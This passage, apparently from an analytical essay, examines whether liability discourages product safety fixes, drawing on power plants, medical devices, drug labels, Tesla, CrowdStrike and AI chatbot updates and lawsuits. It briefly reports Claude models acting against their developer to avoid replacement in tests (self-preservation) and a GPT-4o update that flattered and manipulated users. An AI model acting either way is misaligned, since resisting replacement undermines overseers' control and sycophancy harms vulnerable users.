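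In *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, List, Millimet and McHone (2004) examined more than 2,500 decisions about modifying plants and 2,200 about closing them in New York State in the 1980s. Some counties met federal air quality standards and others did not. Losing the exemption generally cost more in counties that failed the standards, so owners there had more reason to avoid modifications. They modified their plants less often, and the rule did little to make them close old plants sooner.

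A county with dirty air may differ from a clean one in other ways that affect investment. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, used a sudden change in enforcement instead. In November 1999, the Justice Department sued seven power companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work that went back 15 to 20 years. It wanted the plants to install modern equipment or shut down, and to pay up to $27,500 per violation per day. Coal plants without scrubbers now had a lot to lose from any large repair, while plants with scrubbers had much less to lose and served as the comparison group.

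Investment fell at the vulnerable plants, but Bushnell and Wolfram found no discernible effect on emissions or on other inputs such as fuel. In one estimate from their 2006 draft, which covers more than 300 plants, vulnerable plants spent 6.1% less on capital from 1998 to 2002 than they would have if their spending had followed the other group's. Several other estimates were not statistically significant, and the simplest one had the opposite sign. The fuel result was firmer. Power companies had warned that the lawsuits would make plants less efficient, but Bushnell and Wolfram could rule out a loss of even 1%.

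Owners may have postponed only work that did not matter much, or they may have caught up before the damage showed, because the government signalled in 2002 that it would relax enforcement. Making fewer changes did not measurably reduce performance. The same could happen with AI models if a rule mostly discouraged cosmetic changes.

The exemption did more harm by keeping old equipment in use. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, 72 out of 100 boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 44 without the exemption. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The paper estimates that the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage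 a year.

These effects persisted even though Congress had made sulphur pollution more expensive. A 1990 law required the dirtiest plants to hold permits for their emissions starting in 1995, and most others starting in 2000. Paying for each ton of pollution resembles strict liability for a model's continuing harm, because both make it more expensive to keep the old plant or model. The permit requirement evidently did not cancel the advantage of being exempt from buying a scrubber.

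The power plants are good evidence that imposing a large cost on changes can delay improvements. A vendor of exempt hiring software in the EU could face a similar choice between improving its product and keeping its exemption, although software rarely stays in use as long as a coal boiler. The evidence has little bearing on an American chatbot, whose developer loses no exemption by retraining it. It also doesn't show how a jury would react to a later fix.

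### Suppliers that stopped selling to implant makers

In the 1980s, Vitek made the leading implant for damaged jaw joints. The implants began to break apart, patients sued, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. The patients then turned to DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each device, for total revenue of a few thousand dollars. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

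DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In a survey from the early 1990s, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied the effect on medical technology by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had been the subject of the lawsuits, so the comparison mostly covered products such as heart valves and artificial hips.

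According to their 2019 draft, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the other patents. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants also fell relative to those for other high-risk devices. The suppliers' own patents on polymers did not fall, since implants were a tiny part of their business. Foreign implant makers, who could more easily buy materials elsewhere, were much less affected than American ones. This suggests that the shortage of materials, rather than a general loss of confidence in implants, caused most of the decline. In 1998, Congress protected material suppliers from most of these claims, and implant patents recovered four to five years later.

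However, patents measure new inventions, and a fix to an existing product may not need a patent. DuPont was also deciding whether to keep supplying the polymer, not whether to update it. Because it faced claims for supplying the polymer at all, leaving the polymer unchanged would not have protected the company, and its safest course was to leave the market.

An AI developer could do the same. Suppose it sells access to a general-purpose model to a thousand companies, and a few small ones use it in medical products. If one of them goes bankrupt after a patient is injured, the patient may sue the developer, which might then ban medical use. Some implant makers responded to the shortage by stockpiling the old materials, and a medical company might keep running an old model that it had downloaded. Liability would then have left patients with an outdated model because the developer withdrew, not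 because it feared that an update would be used as evidence against it.

### Device makers that waited for lawsuits to end

A second study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), is much more relevant to later fixes. The working paper, which was published in a journal in 2026, followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them were defendants in mass litigation, which typically lasted about seven years. For each year and device category, such as a particular type of hip implant, the study recorded whether each company applied to the FDA to introduce a device.

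In categories that faced lawsuits at some point, companies filed at least one application in 37% of the years without active litigation. During litigation, this share fell by about 40%, which implies roughly 22% of years. The drop came quickly, lasted throughout the lawsuits, and disappeared from about the second year after they ended. The result held when Galasso and Luo also counted major design changes to existing devices with premarket approval. Those changes are more like safety updates than new products are, although many probably had nothing to do with safety.

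Galasso and Luo suggest that companies may have waited because they feared plaintiffs would use a redesign against them. People in the industry told the researchers this was a real worry, and lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit. But Galasso and Luo did not test this explanation directly, and they mention others. Lawsuits cost money and distract managers, and companies may also wait to learn which designs courts and regulators will accept.

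The study's other findings help to choose between these explanations:

| Finding | Fear of creating evidence | Cost and distraction | Waiting for standards to become clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications recover after the lawsuits end | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Other companies in the same category also file fewer, by about half as much | Fits only if they expect to face lawsuits too | Fits poorly | Fits |
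| Defendants file more patents related to safety during the lawsuits | Fits poorly, since plaintiffs can read patents | Fits poorly | Fits |
| For devices with premarket approval, the drop disappears after *Riegel* | Fits | Fits poorly if the remaining lawsuits cost as much | Fits |

The last row concerns the 2008 decision that blocked most claims over the design of fully reviewed devices. Lawsuits against such devices became rarer, and those that remained probably concerned faulty manufacturing more often. A redesign does little to help a plaintiff in that kind of case. The result in the last row is therefore consistent with companies having held back redesigns for fear of juries. It is also consistent with companies having waited for courts to settle what counts as a safe design, and this explanation fits the other findings better.

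Waiting for clearer standards is still an effect of litigation, and it may leave patients without a safer device. The remedy would be different, however, because a company might learn which design the courts will accept from faster trials, but not from a rule that excludes later fixes from evidence.

*Riegel* also affected companies that nobody had sued. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) found that approvals in high-risk categories rose relative to approvals in low-risk ones after the decision. This suggests that companies respond to the law itself and not only to lawsuits in progress. But immunity covered old designs as well as new ones, so the additional approvals were not necessarily for safer replacements. Companies may have found it more attractive to sell risky devices.

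Other research cited by Galasso and Luo suggests the opposite. A study of large American companies in the 1980s found that those with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. Galasso and Luo had earlier found that inventors patented fewer medical devices in states that made it harder to sue doctors. The prospect of liability may therefore encourage companies to develop safer products, while an actual lawsuit delays their release. Devices introduced during and after litigation seemed safer, because a smaller share of the problems reported with them involved injury or death. This is weaker evidence than an injury rate would be, because nobody knows how many patients used each device.

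Galasso and Luo's study is the best evidence from another industry that lawsuits can slow changes to a product, but it probably overstates the effect on a hosted chatbot. A chatbot update helps existing users, whereas a new hip implant does not help people who already have the old one, so releasing it reduces the maker's future damages only for new patients. Device makers can also wait for years, because surgeons may keep using an old implant, but an AI developer that released nothing during a seven-year lawsuit would have no business left. The developer could more easily postpone one repair while continuing to release new models, and Galasso and Luo's data could not show that kind of delay.

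### Drug makers that may not change their own warnings

American drug law treats brand-name and generic makers of the same drug differently. A brand-name maker can strengthen the warning on its label without waiting for FDA approval. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld damages against a brand-name maker for a musician who lost part of her arm after an injection of its anti-nausea drug. The Court reasoned that the company could have added a stronger warning itself.

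A generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name version. Its maker can change the warning only to match a change to the brand-name label or when the FDA tells it to, as the consumer group Public Citizen explains. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), two women developed a crippling nerve disorder after taking a generic form of Reglan, an acid reflux drug. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four. Patients could not sue generic makers for failing to add a warning because the makers could not add one on their own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New warning rule for users of generic drugs is left in limbo* (2016).

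Comparing how soon brand-name and generic drug makers change their labels after learning of a new danger would not isolate the effect of liability. AJMC's *FDA's Generic-Drug Label Rule Draws Controversy* (2014) describes the threat of lawsuits as a strong incentive for brand-name makers to act quickly. Generic makers lack that liability, but they also lack permission to change a label on their own. They would be slower even if every patient could sue them, because they have to wait for someone else to act.

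GaBI Journal's *Brand-name and generics labels don’t match* reports that 68% of drugs with several makers had labels that disagreed about side effects. Most of the differences were small, and they included formatting errors and missing tables as well as outdated warnings. The figure shows that some generic makers fail to copy label changes properly, but not how long makers take to copy them. Public Citizen quotes a study in which only half of newly discovered serious side effects had reached a standard drug reference within seven years of the drug's approval. That delay includes the time needed to discover the side effect, so it doesn't show that companies held back warnings they knew were necessary.

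The rules cause the most trouble when the brand-name maker leaves the market. Public Citizen counted 434 generic drugs with no brand-name version still on sale. Zieve, a lawyer for the group, cited an industry study from 2012 that found 45% of generics sold had no brand-name version on the market. No company selling these drugs has both the power to change the warning first and a reason to fear a lawsuit if it doesn't, so patients depend on the FDA to notice the danger and order a change.

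In 2013, the FDA proposed letting generic drug makers update their warnings independently, which would also have undermined their defence in court. It withdrew the proposal in December 2018, citing commenters' concerns and its own resources (Brennan, 2018, *FDA Withdraws Proposed Rule on Generic Label Changes*). Even if the rule had taken effect, generic makers would have gained permission to update and liability at the same time, so researchers would still have struggled to separate the effects of the two.

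The AI product most like an orphaned generic is an app built on somebody else's model. The app's maker may be unable to retrain the model, and a court might hesitate to blame it for a fault that only the developer could fix. If the developer has closed down or lost interest, there may be nobody who is both able and obliged to act. The comparison is limited because the app's maker can still add a filter, show a warning or switch to another model, and no law requires it to keep its product identical to the original.

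### Tesla's recall by software update

Cars now receive safety updates much as chatbots do. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there, to change its Autopilot driver assistance system. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to pay attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had spent more than two years investigating crashes involving inattentive drivers. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to a recall to end the investigation. It sent the repair over the internet. The update made the warnings to pay attention more prominent and could suspend drivers from using Autopilot if they repeatedly ignored them.

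In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. The agency knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the update, and its own early tests had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the repair, and drivers could easily reverse it. Those crashes alone don't show that the update failed. Even if it had prevented half of all Autopilot crashes, a fleet of two million cars would still have had some. To measure the benefit, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, for similar roads and drivers.

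Tesla released the update while people injured in earlier crashes were suing it, so the fear of creating evidence did not stop it. But NHTSA can order a recall, and Tesla had little to gain from refusing. The episode shows that a regulator can get a safety update released despite pending lawsuits, but not what Tesla would have done on its own. A company that has to satisfy a regulator while denying in court that its product is defective might prefer a mild repair to a thorough one. Tesla also had a commercial reason to prefer a mild repair, because many customers like Autopilot and dislike its warnings.

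*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in Florida in April 2019. A driver using Autopilot dropped his phone, looked away from the road and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages.

The recall came more than four years after that crash, so Rule 407 would normally stop plaintiffs from using it to prove that the 2019 version was defective. Some federal courts do not apply the rule to repairs that an authority required, because excluding the evidence would not encourage repairs that a company had to make anyway. Tesla's recall was formally voluntary, but Tesla made it under pressure from a regulator, so lawyers could argue about whether this exception applies.

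The size of the verdict matters more for the incentive to update, because even a small chance of losing $243 million over one crash gives a company a strong reason to prevent the next one. If, hypothetically, each crash carried a 2% chance of such a verdict, an update that prevented 20 crashes would save about $97 million in expected damages. It would take many pending cases to outweigh that. However, few injuries lead to awards this large, and it is much easier to tell that a car hit somebody than that a chatbot contributed to a suicide.

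### CrowdStrike's faulty update and Delta's lawsuit

Most of the other cases concern changes that companies made late or not at all, but on 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released one too quickly. Its Falcon software protects business computers against attacks and runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack. One of that day's files made Falcon look for a 21st item in a list of only 20, and a faulty checking program had missed the mistake. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

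Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging that a test on a single computer would have revealed the fault. Delta also says it had switched off automatic updates and received the file anyway. In May 2025, the judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrower version of its fraud claim. CrowdStrike says its contract with Delta limits any damages to less than $10 million.

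The contract dispute matters because the limit would remove most of the liability for a bad update. If Delta lost $500 million and the limit were $5 million, CrowdStrike would pay 1% of the loss. Business contracts for AI models often limit liability too, so a developer may have less to fear from an update that disrupts a customer's business than from one that injures a member of the public, who has signed no such contract.

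CrowdStrike responded to the failure by changing how it releases updates, not by sending fewer. It could hardly have sent fewer, since customers pay it to keep up with new attacks. Before the failure, customers could delay new versions of the Falcon program but not the small files, which went to everybody at once. CrowdStrike now tests the files more thoroughly, releases them in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. It published an account of the causes and the repairs in August 2024, after Delta had hired lawyers and threatened to sue. Plaintiffs could quote that account as proof of what the company should have done earlier, but its need to win back customers apparently outweighed that risk.

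This is how liability for an update ought to work. A release that began with 1% of the affected computers would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million, if CrowdStrike had noticed the problem before the next stage. Releasing in stages delays the update for everybody else, which can be serious if an attack is already spreading. We can't tell how much of the change was due to liability, because CrowdStrike also faced angry customers, a falling share price and questions from Congress.

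Staged releases are less effective against the chatbot faults that cause most concern. A crashed computer is obvious within minutes, but dangerous advice may appear only after hours of conversation and injure very few people. Suppose a retrained chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each month, and the developer first releases it to 100,000 users for a month. There is about a 90% chance that none of them will be seriously harmed, so the trial would probably reveal nothing. The developer would need someone to read conversations for earlier signs, such as the model encouraging a user to stop taking medicine.

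## What AI developers have done with deployed models

CrowdStrike gave its customers more control over the timing of updates only after its failure. Business customers of AI developers already have that control over the model itself. Each request their software sends through the developer's API (a programming interface) names the version that should answer. A customer that names a snapshot gets the same weights every time until the developer retires that snapshot. Freezing a model is therefore an ordinary service, and customers have their own reasons for wanting it.

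### Fixed names and moving names

Anthropic doesn't change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and it gives each improved version a new name, according to its *Model IDs and versioning*. Newer names, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, are also fixed, although some customers think they track the latest version because they lack the date that older names contain.

OpenAI offers a model name, chat-latest, that points to whichever model paying ChatGPT users currently get. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four changes to that model between late June and late November 2026. The company suggests using chat-latest to try out improvements and a specific named model for finished products. Google similarly tells developers that the models behind its stable names "usually" don't change, while its "latest" names switch to a new model with each release, after two weeks' notice by email.

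A model's behaviour can change even if its name does not. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. It kept the models' names and then advised customers who send images to repeat their tests.

Businesses want frozen versions partly because an update can change how a model handles work they have already checked. For example, an insurer that uses a model to sort claims may have checked it on 5,000 old ones. A new version may be better on average but still sort some claims differently, so the insurer has to repeat the check before switching. In 2025, Anthropic recommended using specific model versions in finished products because they behave consistently. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, large organisations can use older ChatGPT models for a limited period while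 they adapt their work to the new ones.

### Which fixes reach a frozen version

The weights behind a snapshot stay the same, but the developer can change the systems around them. Anthropic says the parts that may change under a fixed name include safety classifiers (a type of filter) and the router that directs requests. The company in the first section could therefore immediately add a new self-harm filter to every version it hosts, while its retrained model would reach only the customers who switch to it.

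A developer can also send dangerous conversations to another model. By October 2025, OpenAI was moving sensitive ChatGPT conversations to safer models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A user in crisis who had chosen an older model could thus get a reply from a newer one, although the older model had not changed. This protection is part of ChatGPT, so the maker of a companion app that calls an old snapshot through the API would have to build its own.

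Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't replace or filter the copies that people run on their own computers. Google released its Gemma 4 models this way in April 2026. It can publish a better Gemma, but downloaded copies will stay the same until their users replace them, whatever legal advice Google receives. Commenting on a faulty OpenAI update in 2025, Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody could have rolled it back if the model had been open source.

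### How long a frozen version lasts

Hosted versions eventually disappear. OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google set out different terms:

| Developer | Notice before retirement | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for most models and three for specialised ones, but possibly two weeks for previews | Requests fail, though some customers can arrange to keep the model on dedicated computers |
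| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail, but Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they host |
| Google | On Google Cloud, it announces a stable model's date once the next stable version is out | On its developer API, it sends requests for some retired models to their successors |

OpenAI makes an exception to its notice periods for retiring models when safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. This preserves some of the freedom to restrict a dangerous model that O'Brien and colleagues had worried service contracts would limit too much.

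Some model versions now stay in service for only a short time. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 December, a month after announcing the change. Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor requires changes to some customers' software, so automatic replacement can break an application as well as improve it. Anthropic has also shortened the notice it gives before retiring a model, which was at least six months in an older version of its *Model Deprecations*.

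In the economic example, a developer with 40 pending claims needed 3.4 months of further use to recover the cost of a fix, so it would never repair a model that lasts eight weeks. But it would have little reason to leave the fault in the successor, and users would therefore wait weeks for the repair instead of years.

Other versions last much longer. OpenAI still offers two GPT-4o snapshots. The older one dates from August 2024 and will shut down in January 2027, after 29 months.

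### Why Anthropic keeps the models it retires

Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, but it has committed to preserving the old models' weights for the long term. According to Anthropic, retirement forces users who value a particular model to switch to another and prevents researchers from comparing it with later models. The company also sees a safety risk, because a model might act against its developer to avoid replacement, as some Claude models did in test scenarios. It sees a risk to the models' welfare too, though this depends on whether models have interests at all, which nobody knows. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again one day. It also interviews models before retiring them, as Hong describes in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*.

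Preserving old models could matter in court, although Anthropic doesn't give that as a reason for doing it. If a developer has kept the version that a victim used, experts can run it and measure how often it encourages self-harm. The results could help either side. They would also make a later fix less important as evidence, because a jury could learn about the old version directly instead of inferring its faults from the fix.

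Making old models public again would reduce safety. A model from 2025 would return with the weaknesses it had then, unless Anthropic put current filters around it.

### GPT-4o from release to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and, over the next year, made five major updates to it in ChatGPT without changing its name. Most ChatGPT users could not keep using an earlier version.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened another signal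 that had kept sycophancy in check.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. The company changed the system instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because this safety update was a return to an older model, a count of new versions would not include it.

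OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o update on 2 May. It said that releasing the update was the wrong decision and acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for a while. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle changes and to treat concerns about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

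In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many paying customers asked for the old model back, and OpenAI restored it within 24 hours of removing it (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*). OpenAI (2026) explained that some customers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had conceded that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It then restored the model because customers wanted it, which one would not expect of a company preoccupied with lawsuits. However, it was not obvious that everyone would be safer with GPT-5, since GPT-4o received the highest rating for safe advice in the clinical comparison mentioned in the first section.

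OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, though that would be 900,000 people if the share applied to all 900 million who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI said that newer models had taken on the qualities people missed. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) attributes the company's careful tone to users' attachment to a model known for pleasing people.

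OpenAI and Anthropic each kept an older model available for longer in the API, where businesses had built products on it, than in their own chat service. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o stayed available to businesses through the API. The two remaining snapshots, from August and November 2024, predate the sycophantic update. OpenAI will shut them down on 14 January 2027, eleven months after ChatGPT users lost the model. It announced that date only three months ahead, half its normal minimum notice for a general model. Hong reports that Anthropic planned to remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its chat service in May 2026. The model remained in the API until the end of November.

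### How plaintiffs use the version history

The lawyers suing OpenAI mostly present its updates as causes of harm. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a Californian with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt alleges that GPT-4o confirmed his delusion that he was Jesus Christ. The complaint discusses OpenAI's updates of November 2024 and January 2025 alongside his conversations, which shifted from recipes and weightlifting to religion. It alleges that OpenAI designed the updates to deepen users' emotional attachment.

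This claim rests partly on release notes in which OpenAI promised more natural writing, tailored to its audience. A sentence written to advertise an improvement can therefore be used as evidence of a dangerous design. The timing alone proves little, because Lines had also bought a paid subscription and was using ChatGPT much more often, and a manic episode could have changed the subjects he raised with any version.

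It also matters which version each person used. The Lines complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave overly supportive but disingenuous answers. That admission was about the April 2025 update, but the conversations the complaint describes took place in March or earlier. OpenAI can argue that it was talking about a different model. The plaintiffs can answer that earlier versions had the same fault and the April update only made it worse.

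In a second case, Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old, died by suicide on 2 June 2025, five weeks after the rollback. His father alleges that ChatGPT fostered an intense relationship with his son and then gave him instructions, according to Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. If those allegations are true, undoing the April update did not remove the danger.

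The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their amended complaint alleges that the company twice weakened its rules for conversations about self-harm in the year before his death. The Lines complaint alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o to one week. No court has decided whether these allegations are true. They all concern changes that allegedly made the product more dangerous, so the threat of liability gives a company a reason to test such changes or not make them, but no reason to withhold a repair.

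One complaint comes closer to using a safeguard against the company that built it. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman alleges that GPT-4o reinforced the delusions of a former boyfriend who was stalking her. She also alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and deactivated it in August 2025, and that an employee later restored it. Her lawyers cite the flag as evidence that OpenAI knew he was dangerous. They also argue that the fact that OpenAI has a special category for such content suggests the problem is widespread.

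A company without a flagging system would have left no flag for the plaintiff's lawyers to find. This is the stronger version of the fear described in the first section, that looking for danger creates evidence that the company knew about it. But according to the complaint, the system worked as it should have, and the main accusation is that an employee overruled it. OpenAI could reduce its legal exposure by keeping the system on and acting on its flags.

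Lines also sues for negligent undertaking, a version of the doctrine that Gringras discusses. The worry that a partly effective safeguard could be legally worse than none therefore has a basis in actual litigation, though the claim has not yet been tested at trial. Lines also asks the court to order OpenAI to add safeguards, and a court would have less to order if a company had already added them voluntarily.

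OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service" and not a product (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). If the court agrees, the plaintiffs lose much of the advantage that *Ault* gives them.

### What OpenAI changed after the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI had begun to change ChatGPT before the Raines sued. In early August 2025, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it was developing better ways to detect distress.

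On 26 August, the day the Raine suit became public, OpenAI published a post describing how its safeguards could fail in long conversations and how its filters sometimes rated content as less severe than it was. It said it was adjusting the filters' thresholds. A spokesperson repeated the point about long conversations to the press, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. A cautious lawyer would probably not have welcomed that statement, because the Raines' case concerned the kind of failure it described.

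A week later, OpenAI published a plan for the next 120 days, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It promised parental controls within a month and said the work was already under way. OpenAI also said it would route conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) summarises the plan. OpenAI introduced the parental controls in September.

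On 3 October, 38 days after the suit, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the 15 August version. Each figure is the share of replies without disallowed content, except in the last row.

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that a user intends self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
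| Signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Made-up answers to factual questions (lower is better) | 49% | 52% |

The update made the model much safer in the areas it was meant to improve and slightly worse in a few others. The increase in made-up answers is small, but it can still matter across hundreds of millions of users. This illustrates why a developer might worry that a fix could cause harm.

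The largest gains are probably exaggerated because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If a model's replies vary between attempts, some of the failures would disappear on a second attempt even without an update. Real conversations are a better guide. OpenAI estimated that the rate of undesired replies about suicide and self-harm in those conversations fell by 65%.

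OpenAI also had clinicians compare the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about self-harm. They found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model, though they agreed with one another on only 71–77% of their ratings. All of these figures measure replies, and the number of injuries the update prevented remains unknown. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.35 million people at 900 million weekly users.

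Publishing these numbers was legally risky. The 65% figure implies that the August version gave nearly three times as many undesired replies as the updated one. OpenAI also compared the update with GPT-4o, the model that many of the plaintiffs had used. It published the numbers anyway, two months after the Raines sued in California, where *Ault* may let jurors hear about the update.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for the company to notify when they may need support. It also said that OpenAI would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". A company facing lawsuits would say this whether or not it was true, so its release dates are better evidence. Later in 2026, OpenAI added summaries that carry safety-relevant context from one conversation to another. With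 them, the then-default model's safe-response score rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others.

Liability evidently did not make OpenAI cautious about every change. While the suits were pending, it also planned to loosen some of ChatGPT's restrictions. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, it promised fewer unnecessary refusals and less preachy replies, and said it was working on a version for adults.

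### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character Technologies, the defendant in the *Garcia* case from the first section, also changed its companion service, Character.AI, while the case was pending. In December 2024, two months after Megan Garcia sued, the company introduced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers. In November 2025, it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

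The ban went much further than a filter because it ended the main use of the service for a whole group of customers. It also gave plaintiffs an argument that the company could have done the same before any child was hurt. But every teenager who kept talking to its characters was a possible future claimant, and a ban ends that risk more reliably than retraining does. In the first section's inequality, the saving in future damages (S) probably outweighed the extra damages on old claims (E).

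But using a ban to make the product safer also took the characters away from teenagers who had used them harmlessly. Patients who take a drug safely lose it in the same way if its maker withdraws it instead of strengthening the warning. Strong liability can push companies to withdraw products as well as repair them, as it did with DuPont and the makers of implants.

### Whether lawsuits delayed any of these updates

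Both companies released safety changes to address the kinds of faults that families were suing them over at the time, and OpenAI published figures that made its older models look worse. This is strong evidence against the idea that developers generally stop updating their models once they face legal claims.

The record of these changes doesn't show that liability caused them, and it doesn't rule out that liability held some back. Newspapers were covering the deaths, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI, Character Technologies and several other companies to explain how they protected children from harm by companion chatbots. Competitors were offering parents and businesses alternatives. These pressures all favour quick, visible repairs. They could have outweighed a real fear among developers of creating evidence against themselves. If so, that fear might still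 keep developers from fixing a fault that no journalist has noticed.

The timing of OpenAI's updates doesn't show whether lawyers slowed the work either. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system instructions within three days of completing the April 2025 release, while its October update came more than five weeks after the Raine suit. But the first fix was a change of text followed by a return to an existing model, while the second required new training, new tests and advice from clinicians. A better comparison would be with similar faults at a developer that nobody had sued, but that developer would also have read about the Raine case and might have changed its own plans.

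If an AI developer withheld a finished repair on a lawyer's advice, no changelog would show the repair, and the advice would normally stay confidential. Lawyers do give such advice in other industries, according to medical device makers who spoke to Galasso and Luo.

The lawsuits may produce better evidence. In American courts, attorney-client privilege protects a lawyer's advice but generally not the underlying facts, such as the date a new version passed its tests. If OpenAI's records showed that the October update had been ready on 1 September, the plaintiffs could ask its engineers under oath whether users waited another month because of further testing, a shortage of computing power or the Raine case.
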